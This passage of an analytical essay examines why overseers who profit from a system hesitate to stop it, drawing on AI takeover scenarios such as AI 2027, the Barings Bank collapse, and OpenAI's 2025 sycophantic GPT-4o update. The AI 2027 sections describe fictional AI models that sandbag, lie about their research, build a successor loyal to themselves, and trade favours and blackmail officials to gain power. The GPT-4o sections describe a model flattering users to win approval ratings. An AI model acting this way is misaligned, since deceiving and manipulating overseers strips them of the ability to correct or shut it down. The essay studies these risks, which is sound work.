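In other cases the AI never has to leave its confinement. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. The employees gain only a little, by keeping their jobs and avoiding blame, but that may be enough to give the AI practical control. Unlike Acemoglu's auditor, who feared the manager she was checking, these employees are held back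 only by the AI's record.

In what Sotala calls the gradual takeover, companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another to AI systems. They know this is risky, but the systems are profitable and pleasant to have, and by the time the AIs make all the decisions, they have become indispensable to society as a whole. This can happen without any of the AIs having planned it.

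### *AI 2027* and the committee vote

*AI 2027*, a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues, gives the fullest account of a decision to keep using a suspect model. They published it in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each of its models to help build the next. By September 2027 its latest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. It also runs much of the company day to day.

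Agent-4 is misaligned, but OpenBrain has no proof. Some copies of the model do better on certain safety research tasks when random noise is added to their workings, as if they had otherwise been holding back. Tests of the model's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover more than its work requires. But those tests are known for false alarms, and each finding could have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and return to the older Agent-3 until it understands what is going on.

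A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the outcry leads the White House to tighten its control of OpenBrain and set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee must decide whether the company may keep using Agent-4 internally. The main argument against stopping is that DeepCent, a Chinese company, is only two months behind. If the United States paused alone, it could lose its lead unless it sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise, with extra safety training for Agent-4, that would let the company continue at almost full speed.

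The officials and company leaders on the committee have different things to lose. The officials are supposed to protect the American lead, among other things, so their conflict is closer to one between duties than to a conflict of interest. The company's leaders also have a commercial stake. In the scenario, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and leads a 30% rise in the stock market. The leaders' jobs are also less secure than usual, because the White House has just considered replacing the chief executive.

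*AI 2027* has two endings, and in both a committee votes 6–4 on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the majority votes to keep using it. The company makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and the company's leaders are too easily convinced that they have dealt with the problem. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. The systems gain more power until 2030, when an AI descended from both Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart kills almost everyone.

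In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, public pressure and their own fears lead six members to vote for caution. OpenBrain first restricts communication between the copies of Agent-4 and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They find that the copies have told contradictory lies about their research, and OpenBrain shuts the model down. This slows OpenBrain's research, because Agent-4 could speed up AI research by a factor of 70 and its safer replacement at first manages only a factor of 20. By December the American and Chinese systems are about equally capable. The President compensates by shutting down the rival American projects and selling most of their computing capacity to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%.

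So the same evidence leads to opposite decisions, depending on one or two votes. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for a way people might keep control. The writers therefore chose to let the committee go either way, and real release decisions in 2026 are better evidence of how such choices turn out. In the slowdown ending, stopping was feasible because OpenBrain still had Agent-3 to fall back on and the government could make up some of the lost ground.

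### Favours from Agent-5

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, officials also benefit from Agent-5 in a way that is closer to bribery. By December 2027, cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress are consulting it, most of them for hours every day. Losing it would feel to them like working without a laptop and losing a best friend at the same time. People who refuse to use it fall behind rivals who do.

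Agent-5 starts to trade favours quietly. It might tell an official that a senator is interested in some project, and suggest that she would support the official's plans in return for help with it. The senator gets the help, the official gets her vote, and Agent-5 gains influence over both, without either having to know that it has aims of its own. It could perhaps attempt a coup instead, but people might still be able to switch it off, so it prefers to build up its position inside existing institutions.

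The number of people who benefit then grows. In 2028 investors put trillions of dollars into special economic zones that AI manages, and workers move there for high salaries and shares in the companies. By late 2029 the early investors have become trillionaires, which makes it easy to persuade people to open more zones. The individual benefits in *AI 2027* are ordinary, such as pay, votes and good advice, but they become dangerous because nearly everyone who could object receives one.

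### How the authors have revised their views

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have revised the scenario's dates more than its events. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead estimate that AI progress has run at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

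The update forecasts when a company will have an "Automated Coder", which it defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone in effect measures how indispensable the AI has become. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive in mid-2027. Halstead is more cautious and gives a 60% chance that it arrives by January 2030.

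Some of the errors affect the committee vote. The update finds no sign that China has merged its AI projects or given priority to acquiring computing power, as the scenario expected by mid-2026. It describes the forecast of public concern as the scenario's largest mistake. The scenario has 20% of Americans naming AI as the country's most important problem in October 2027, but the survey used to track this had shown no progress towards that figure. The update does suggest that people pay more attention to AI than they did a year earlier. In the slowdown ending, public pressure helps to produce the majority for caution. If that pressure stays weak, a real committee would have one less reason to accept the drawbacks of stopping.

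More competition could also give a company more to lose by pausing its AI. Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a follow-up scenario, gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, each only a month behind, and departs from the original over the shutdown of Agent-4. With rivals that close, a company could lose its lead by pausing even briefly.

### Who gains, and whether the AI intends it

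The scenarios differ most in what the AI intends, as the table shows.

| Scenario | Who gains | What they gain | Does the AI intend to buy leniency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, the bribe | One Magma employee | A promotion or stolen money | Yes, in return for a higher reward |
| Cotra, after deployment | Magma as a whole | Profits and discoveries | Partly, since results earn reward and keep people satisfied |
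| Bostrom, the sandbox | Researchers and industries | Careers, prestige and future income | Not necessarily |
| Sotala, voluntary release | Businesses and their owners | Lower costs and survival against competitors | Not necessarily |
| *AI 2027*, the vote | Company leaders and officials | A lead over China, and the company's position | Partly |
| *AI 2027*, Agent-5's favours | Politicians, officials and investors | Support, advice and wealth | Yes |

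*AI 2027* gives two reasons why Agent-4 does its work well. Training left it with an impulse to complete tasks, and it understands that people would notice and retrain it if it stopped being useful. The scenario compares Agent-4 to a corporation trying to capture a regulator, the relationship that Laffont and Tirole modelled. The committee would have just as much to lose by stopping Agent-4 whichever motive was behind its good work.

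Only the employee in the appendix and the politicians in the race ending receive something an AI gives to influence them. The others gain because the system is useful, so the relevant quantity for them is B, the overseer's own loss from acting.

### Why a capable AI might prefer deception

An AI that offers a bribe reveals that it wants something it shouldn't have, and the person it approaches may report it. If it can deceive that person instead, its aim stays hidden. A highly capable AI would presumably realise this and so might never bribe anyone.

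The scenarios are largely consistent with this objection. Cotra considers bribery less likely than soft manipulation, partly because people would react so strongly if they discovered it. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 mostly follows the rules and does something nefarious, such as blackmailing an official, only when it is extremely sure it won't be caught. The objection seems right for an explicit offer to a stranger who has no reason to keep it secret.

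It is weaker once the overseer already has evidence. Agent-4's attempt to deceive OpenBrain at least partly fails, since OpenBrain's researchers write a memo that reaches the newspapers. After that, the committee's decision depends on how much its members would lose by acting on what they know. The same is true of the sales manager who has the log in front of her.

An AI that benefits people unconditionally also makes no offer that they could report. If Alex simply gave its colleagues good ideas, they might still be reluctant to see it retrained. Benefits can make people easier to deceive as well. In the race ending, OpenBrain's leaders accept weak reassurance because they want to continue, whereas people with nothing to gain might have asked harder questions.

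A company's risk assessment, such as one of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports or Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, needs to treat deception and inducement separately. An assessor who asks only whether a model could mislead staff would miss an employee who knows the truth and gains by hiding it.

### Whether commercial motives make bribery unnecessary

Bribery may also seem unnecessary. If a company already expects to earn billions from a model, its leaders have enough reason to keep it running, and a bribe from the model would add almost no incentive. The scenarios Bostrom and Sotala describe don't include one.

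This is probably correct as a prediction about companies, but it doesn't reduce the danger. A company could be slow to act on a warning about its model even if the model is honest.

The objection also assumes that everyone in a company wants the same thing. Cotra's bribe works against Magma's commercial interest because, as Cotra points out, training could not improve Alex as Magma wants if Alex always received the maximum reward. An AI that wanted false rewards would have to find an individual willing to act against the company. At OpenBrain, the safety team argues for a pause that the company's leaders are reluctant to accept. Profits that persuade a chief executive may do little to persuade a researcher whose job is to find problems, but a personal benefit could.

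Commercial motives can also make companies cautious, but mainly about faults that customers notice. A model that insults users or deletes a client's code is hard to sell, so Cotra expects companies to fix such behaviour even if they never consider a takeover. The profit motive gives companies less reason to guard against a model that behaves well every day but might cause a disaster later, because until then they see only good results.

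If commercial motives alone are enough to cause this failure, it should also occur without AI, wherever managers profit from the success of someone they are supposed to check.

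## Barings Bank: managers whose bonuses depended on the trader they supervised

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed on 26 February 1995 because Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, had secretly lost £827 million. His managers thought he was making large profits, and their bonuses depended partly on the profits he reported. The British government announced an inquiry the next day, and the resulting report, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), is the main account of the failure. The Board mostly blamed ignorance and confusion, and it is harder to establish how much the bonuses contributed.

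### Trading and settlement in the same hands

From 1992 Leeson was both general manager and head trader of the subsidiary Barings Futures Singapore. Futures contracts on Japan's Nikkei 225 share index traded in Singapore and Osaka, sometimes at slightly different prices. Leeson's job was to buy the contract where it was cheaper, sell the same amount where it was more expensive, and reverse both trades once the gap had closed. The two positions offset each other, so a rise or fall in Japanese shares hardly mattered. He could also carry out clients' orders. According to *Not Just One Man*, a case study that quotes the inquiry at length, Barings gave him no authority to take other positions and never allowed him to sell options.

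Leeson did both, and lost money almost from the start. He hid the losses in account 88888, which the Singapore office had opened in July 1992 as an error account for trades that staff couldn't immediately reconcile. He asked a systems consultant to remove the account from the daily reports to London.

Leeson could also create profits by trading between the bank's own accounts. On 20 January 1995, for example, he bought 6,984 Nikkei contracts for account 88888 from the account that held his authorised trades. The price on the exchange floor was 18,950, but the office's books showed an average of 19,019. The difference gave the authorised account a profit of 240 million yen and account 88888 an equal loss. Barings as a whole gained nothing, but the managers who followed the authorised account saw a profit.

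The false prices went unchallenged because Leeson also ran the back office, where staff confirm and settle trades and check the trader's records against those of the exchange. Banks normally keep this work separate from trading, so that someone with the exchange's own figures can catch a price the trader has invented. In Singapore, the staff who should have caught the false prices took instructions from Leeson. Separation can protect a bank even when the trader's manager would prefer not to know about a discrepancy, because someone else sees it first, but only if that person can report it without going through the trader or the manager.

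The one remaining check on Leeson was his need for cash. Exchanges require deposits, called margin, and they require more as a position loses money. Leeson couldn't pay these without cash from Barings' other offices, so his hidden losses forced him to request funds from them.

### Profits, bonuses and transfers

*Not Just One Man* reproduces the inquiry's comparison of what Leeson reported with what he actually made.

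| Period | Reported profit | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | Loss of £21 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | Loss of £185 million |
| 1995, until the collapse | £18.6 million | Loss of £619 million |

Closing his remaining positions brought the total loss to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

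Barings paid out about half its profits as bonuses. Its draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million after it had set aside the same amount for staff. Davis (1995), in *Barings brought down by old-style approach*, subtracted Leeson's true loss and found that the bonus pool would have shrunk to £9.9 million. So nearly everyone at the bank, knowingly or not, stood to lose from accurate accounts.

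Leeson was due a bonus of £450,000 for 1994, after £130,000 for the year before. Mary Walz, one of his bosses in London, had received £300,000 for 1993. The day before the news broke, the deputy chairman, Andrew Tuckey, handed her a slip of paper promising £500,000, according to The Independent's *Sacked Barings head 'was promised bonus of pounds 500,000'* (1996). Peter Norris, the chief executive of the investment bank, would have received £1 million in March 1995 if Barings had kept to its profit target.

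Meanwhile the bank was paying for the losses. London and Tokyo had sent Singapore $354 million by the end of 1994, and they sent another $835 million in the next two months. *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank* (Gleeson and Eisenhammer, 1995) puts the total at £760 million, more than twice the bank's capital. Kenneth Clarke, the finance minister, told Parliament that nobody had independently checked Singapore's requests for money or tried to match them to known trades. He added that Barings appeared to be lending clients more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million, and that its managers never asked why (Hansard, 1995).

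### The warnings and what followed

The clearest early warning came in August 1994, when the bank's own auditors reported that Leeson's control of both trading and settlement was an "excessive concentration of powers" and that he could override the controls. They recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and approving the reconciliations with the exchange and with the bank's own accounts. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told them that Leeson would stop immediately. Leeson never gave up any of these duties, and no senior manager in London checked whether he had.

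The same audit gave managers a reason to leave Leeson alone. According to the Independent's *Dutch clinch Barings deal*, the auditor advised that Barings could maintain its profitability if it kept Leeson "as long as possible", because losing him to a competitor would erode the Singapore office's profits. The auditor also accepted that Leeson would have to stay active in both the front and back offices because the back office lacked experienced staff.

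Several more warnings followed over the next six months. Gleeson (1995) describes some of them in *How Leeson's deceit went unchecked for months*, using a confidential report to the bank's administrators.

| Date | Warning | What followed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1994 | London's concern about the extent of Leeson's trading led the group treasurer, Tony Hawes, to plan a visit | Leeson arranged at the last minute to be in London | Gleeson and Eisenhammer |
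| November to December 1994 | Walz and her superior, Ron Baker, couldn't get detailed answers about Singapore's accounts | Barings commissioned a report, then gave the remaining reconciliation to Jones and Leeson | Gleeson |
| From November 1994 | Requests for dollars usually came in round sums, split equally between clients and the bank | Hawes blamed poor bookkeeping and visited in February; London kept paying | *Not Just One Man* |
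| 11 January 1995 | The Singapore exchange wrote about a shortfall of about $116 million in account 88888 | Jones let Leeson draft the reply | *Not Just One Man* |
| 27 January 1995 | The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, asked about Barings' large positions | Managers assumed that the positions offset each other | *Not Just One Man* |
| January to February 1995 | The external auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, asked about $83 million apparently owed by an American firm | Leeson supplied a false confirmation and false proof of payment | Gleeson |

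Managers did respond to several of these warnings, but twice they relied on Leeson to investigate himself. The equal split in the funding requests should have been easy to recognise as false, because the bank's positions and its clients' would almost never need identical deposits day after day. The London office could also have run the exchange's margin program and found that Leeson was asking for too much money.

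### What the inquiry blamed

According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's summary, the Board blamed an almost total failure of controls and "managerial confusion". It found the business fairly simple and concluded that a number of people had failed to do their jobs properly.

Much of the evidence concerns how little managers knew about Leeson's trading. The chairman, Peter Baring, told the inquiry that he found Leeson's earnings "pleasantly surprising", but he didn't know which trades produced them. Senior managers assumed that most of the profit came from Nikkei contracts, although Leeson had reported about five times as much from Japanese government bonds. The Board found that neither Baker nor Walz knew how the Singapore exchange's trading floor worked. They believed that good communications between offices and a large flow of client orders gave Barings an advantage, but such an advantage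 would have been surprising in a market where anyone could trade.

The reporting lines made it easy for each manager to assume that someone else was supervising Leeson. James Bax, who headed the region, thought Leeson answered to Baker or Walz on trading and to London on settlement. Jones thought his role was only administrative. Walz believed that a manager in Tokyo supervised Leeson day to day, but that manager said Baker had told him Leeson would report to London. Clarke told Parliament that nobody had accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities throughout 1994.

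The inquiry said much less about self-interest. Gordon Brown, the opposition's finance spokesman, told Parliament that, according to the report, executive pay depended heavily on profits from derivatives, the class of contracts that includes futures and options. But none of the Board's five main lessons for management, as the Reserve Bank of Australia lists them, concerns pay. It was Davis, a journalist, who concluded that the bonus system was an important reason nobody at the top asked obvious questions.

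The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings* reports that inspectors in a separate Singapore inquiry accused Norris and Bax of playing down the $83 million discrepancy and discouraging an independent investigation. Both men denied it. The inspectors conjectured that Norris wouldn't have wanted a larger failure to come out, because he had taken over the securities business after losses of £11 million under his predecessor. The motive they conjectured did not involve his bonus. The Singapore authorities later decided not to prosecute Bax or Jones, according to the South China Morning Post's *Bax escapes Barings prosecution*.

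A British court later banned Tuckey, Baker and Anthony Gamby, the head of settlements, from serving as company directors for four to six years. As *Directors' Duties* explains, the judge found them seriously incompetent for failing to understand Leeson's business and stay informed about it. He also held that higher-paid directors can reasonably face greater responsibilities, so their large bonuses made their inattention harder to excuse.

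### Telling self-interest from ignorance

Norris told a parliamentary committee that his expected bonus had no effect on his conduct. In the same testimony, reported in The Independent's *Norris*, he said that "critical faculties are less evident" when reports are consistently positive. This plausibly describes honest complacency, but it also describes how a benefit could influence someone without their noticing. Even a sincere denial therefore can't show that the bonus didn't affect him.

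Walz's case shows how large B, an overseer's own loss from reporting a problem, could be. Tuckey told an employment tribunal that she would probably have received only a "minimal" bonus if the bank had detected Leeson earlier, so her B was close to £500,000. He also called profitability "by far and away the most important aspect" of bonuses in her department, according to The Independent's *Leeson boss 'deserved no big bonus'* (1996). Walz denied that bonuses depended on the bank's profits. Each had a reason to describe the scheme as they did, because she was suing for the money and he was giving evidence in a case the bank was defending.

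A large bonus doesn't show that Walz knew of anything to report. She and Baker had asked for better answers about the Singapore accounts in late 1994, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had wanted to stay ignorant. Any manager who understood the scale of the losses also had a strong reason to act. At the end of 1994 the hidden loss was just over £200 million and the group's capital was around £350 million, so Barings might have survived if the loss had been exposed then. Hiding it would have protected one year's bonus but risked the whole bank. It therefore seems unlikely that many senior people knew how much Leeson had lost.

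The Bank of England also missed the fraud, though it had no share in the bonus pool. This suggests that ignorance alone was enough to cause much of the failure, although the Bank relied partly on what Barings' managers told it. But two of the most specific warnings came from the Singapore exchange and the external auditors, who didn't share in the pool either. They may have asked sharper questions because they had no bonus at stake, or because they saw different records.

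Ignorance explains the response to the internal audit less well. Managers didn't need to understand derivatives to take four duties away from Leeson, and Jones had already promised to do it. The auditor's concern about keeping a profitable trader is direct evidence that profit entered the discussion, but that concern was for the bank's income and doesn't prove that anyone was protecting a personal bonus. Managers also had a more ordinary reason to delay, since they thought a full-time risk manager in Singapore would have too little to do.

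Honest and self-interested managers could easily have acted alike. Managers who believed in the profits had a reason not to upset the trader who produced them, and those who doubted the profits had a reason not to investigate. Either might have left him in charge of settlement as well as trading. Comparing how quickly the same managers acted on audit findings at offices that made little money would give better evidence of their motives. Separating trading from settlement would have helped with both kinds of manager, while changing when and how the bank paid bonuses, for example by making them recoverable, would help only with the self-interested ones.

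### How far the comparison with AI holds

Leeson's reported profit was a favourable metric that benefited his supervisors unconditionally, and nobody has shown that he offered them a bargain. The sales manager with the AI agent is in much the same position as those supervisors. The auditor's wish to keep Leeson from joining a competitor also resembles the reluctance to suspend a system that has become indispensable.

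The same safeguard applies to AI agents. A company that lets an agent both carry out transactions and reconcile the accounts gives it Leeson's two jobs. If the agent can alter the records, its supervisor can't rely on them to find out what it has done. Having another copy of the agent reconcile the accounts might not be enough, because both copies could make the same error or have the same aim.

But Barings also involved deception. The sales manager has accurate figures and a log, while Leeson's managers had false profit figures and mostly incomplete records. Their bonuses depended on an error that an investigation would have exposed. An AI agent's sales can be real, so the manager's incentive to leave the agent alone could last longer than it did at Barings.

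Leeson's motives are not evidence about an AI system's. He had a salary, a bonus and a career to protect, and he could go to prison, as he later did in Singapore under a six-and-a-half-year sentence. His motives are also uncertain. After his arrest he said he had been trying to protect his colleagues' bonuses. If that is true, he benefited them deliberately. But he said it while trying to have his trial moved to Britain, and he declined to cooperate with the Board's inquiry, which couldn't determine why he had acted as he did.

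## GPT-4o in 2025: user metrics against the judgement of testers

A supervised system can win approval with accurate figures as well as with false ones like Leeson's profits. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, released an update to its model GPT-4o largely because test users liked it. They did like it, but the update flattered people and encouraged their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

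### How OpenAI checked an update

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024, and OpenAI changed it several times a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes how the company trained and reviewed each version. The training included reinforcement learning, the reward-based method that the fictional Magma uses on Alex. OpenAI's reward signals measured whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them.

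OpenAI then tested each candidate's mathematics, coding and conversation on standard test sets. Expert testers talked to it at length, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that automated tests might miss. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm that a malicious user might do. Finally, OpenAI ran a small A/B test, in which different users get different versions of a product, and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

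No check before launch specifically measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them regardless of the truth. OpenAI's rules for its models already discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process. A test was feasible, since OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

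### A reward for approval

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that although each change had looked beneficial by itself, together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. Two changes to the training then each raise that share by ten percentage points. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69. With both, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes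 the model towards flattery. Engineers who tested each change separately would not have seen the reversal.

A user who rates an answer is an overseer in a small way, because the rating helps to correct the model. A flattering answer benefits that user before they rate it. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A different rater would not have been flattered and might have rated the answer lower.

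The same problem then affected the A/B test. Training had made the model better at winning approval, and the test measured approval again, partly with the same buttons, so a good result was likely whether or not the update served people well. This could happen without GPT-4o planning it, knowing that OpenAI used the ratings to choose between versions, or preferring one version over another. Other changes in the update could have contributed to the flattery, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Controlled experiments can change one reward at a time, so they are better suited to measuring how much training on approval contributes to flattery.

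### The decision to launch

Before OpenAI launched the update, the automated tests of the model's behaviour and the A/B test generally looked good, but some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". According to OpenAI, it had to decide whether to hold back the update only because of these subjective impressions, despite the good results. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as the wrong call.

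The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that engineers had created many versions of the update and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly.

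The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the people who approved the launch. If it did, they overruled a much clearer objection than "slightly off" suggests.

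In either case, the testers had only impressions to support their view, while the people who favoured the launch had numbers from real users. Lambert thinks this explains much of the decision, because AI researchers make progress by improving measurable scores and find it risky to rely on qualitative judgement. Sterz and colleagues identify a similar problem, in which overseers hold back from an intervention they expect to have trouble justifying.

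The rollback did not remove the sycophancy either. OpenAI returned to a version from late March called GG, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG had improved at mathematics, science and coding, and that OpenAI didn't want to lose these gains by going back further. The sales manager faces a similar choice, since she can't stop her agent's irregular logins without losing its sales for a while.

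### Return rates and the 5% goal

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that when OpenAI began tracking usage in early 2023, some colleagues found this controversial and asked why it mattered. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company tracks return rates because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

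A Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes internal dashboards that showed employees how much GPT-4o added to ChatGPT's daily users. The company promoted the numbers at staff meetings and on Slack. One person who had worked on the model called the increase from training on user preferences a "'wow' bump". Early versions trained heavily on user preferences had shown little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some staff had warned that relying on the method too much could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using it for later updates.

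In August, after the rollback, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less flattering and pushed back more against delusional thinking. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees with access to the company's Slack, report that the message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

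A goal like this makes daily use a favourable metric for everyone who has to meet it. It doesn't necessarily lead to a worse model, since people also return to a chatbot because it works. But useful and flattering answers can both raise return rates, so a manager who relies on those rates can't tell which kind caused an increase. The goal dates from six months after HH, so it can't explain that launch and is better evidence of how the company measured success afterwards.

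### What is known about motives

These accounts include no claim that a manager launched HH to protect a bonus or knowingly accepted that it would harm people, and no details of how OpenAI paid those involved. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) listed among its open questions who had authorised the release and what the company knew about the risk beforehand. In the Barings case, investigators could put a figure on Walz's promised bonus, but for GPT-4o there is no comparable estimate of B, the amount an overseer would lose by acting.

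Lambert calls the launch a simple error of training and evaluation, though many respected people in AI believed that OpenAI had intended the change and reversed it only because users complained. He adds that the people who shape model behaviour at leading laboratories aren't thinking about user retention at all. That may be true of the researchers he spoke to, but it is harder to apply to the product managers, since Turley himself said that retention was an explicit measure for them.

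The quick rollback is also evidence against the view that OpenAI knowingly traded safety for growth. A company that wanted the extra use above all else would probably have kept HH for longer than a weekend, although public ridicule gave OpenAI a commercial reason to act as well. It is more likely that staff released HH because they were used to trusting the metrics and the metrics were good. They may also have welcomed the result because it made their product look successful. As with Leeson's managers, their outward behaviour would be the same whether they knowingly accepted the risk or trusted the numbers.

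The harm is difficult to attribute to one version of GPT-4o. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine of them were hospitalised and three died. HH was available for only a few days, while earlier versions of GPT-4o remained in use for months. OpenAI and some observers say it is still unclear how far chatbots cause such crises, and whether the same people would have become ill anyway. OpenAI does acknowledge that launching HH was a mistake.

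### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default on 7 August 2025, it also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, which received 10,000 upvotes, in which a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Within days OpenAI restored paying subscribers' access to GPT-4o. According to Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*, Altman said the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, but promised only to watch usage while deciding how long to keep it.

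*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts from those days with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show what most users thought. Lai also found that posts describing the change as a loss of choice were more likely to demand rights for users, but this correlation doesn't show that the loss of choice caused the demands.

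A second dispute was directly about a safety measure. In September 2025 Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Users started a petition against this, but OpenAI kept the switching, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*. This is the clearest example of users opposing a restriction on the model while they could still use it.

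OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company explained that it had restored the model in 2025 because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said that newer models had more personality and more ways to adjust their tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It acknowledged that losing access would frustrate some people.

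The announcement did not give safety as a reason. But OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer alternatives, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, Schechner (2026), *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*. In October 2025 Altman had promised to keep the model available to paying adults, so retiring it also broke a recent promise to its supporters.

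Estimates of how many people lost access vary widely because OpenAI published only a percentage. Fortune (2026) applied 0.1% to an estimated 100 million daily users to get about 100,000 people. TechRadar's *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life* used more than 800 million weekly users to get about 800,000. Counting daily users fits OpenAI's wording better, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries put daily use in the hundreds of millions, which would make the group at least 200,000. The percentage may also understate demand. Campaigners pointed out that free users couldn't select GPT-4o, and that ChatGPT kept switching other users to newer models.

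The organised campaign was much smaller. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) draws on 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. A petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures by October 2026, according to ITHome, but only a little over 30 people attended a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters after the retirement. By then some campaigners were asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that others could run it, which would have made it almost impossible to withdraw. ITHome reported that OpenAI had not replied.

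OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that software developers could still use GPT-4o through the company's API after the model's partial shutdown in February. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives January 2027 as the end of that access.

### How beneficiaries become a constituency

These users had no formal power over OpenAI's decisions, but they could complain publicly and cancel their subscriptions, which made it harder for managers to withdraw GPT-4o. In the economic model, they resemble the other people who gain when a supervisor stays silent, such as the vendor of the sales agent. The users' losses become part of B if they can pass those losses on to the person who decides.

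Users who lose a favourite model are easier to organise than the people whom the change would protect, because they notice the loss the same day and can name what is missing. Someone who avoids a delusional episode because the new model disagreed with them will probably never know it. A company that counts messages will therefore hear mostly from people who want the old model back, even if more people benefit from the change.

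The reasons users gave suggest that a technically better replacement may not satisfy them. Among the posts in Wu's collection that stated a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only about 2% of the posts Wu could analyse were mainly about alternatives or ways of switching. People who had used the model longer might lose more shared history, which a replacement with higher mathematics scores would not restore.

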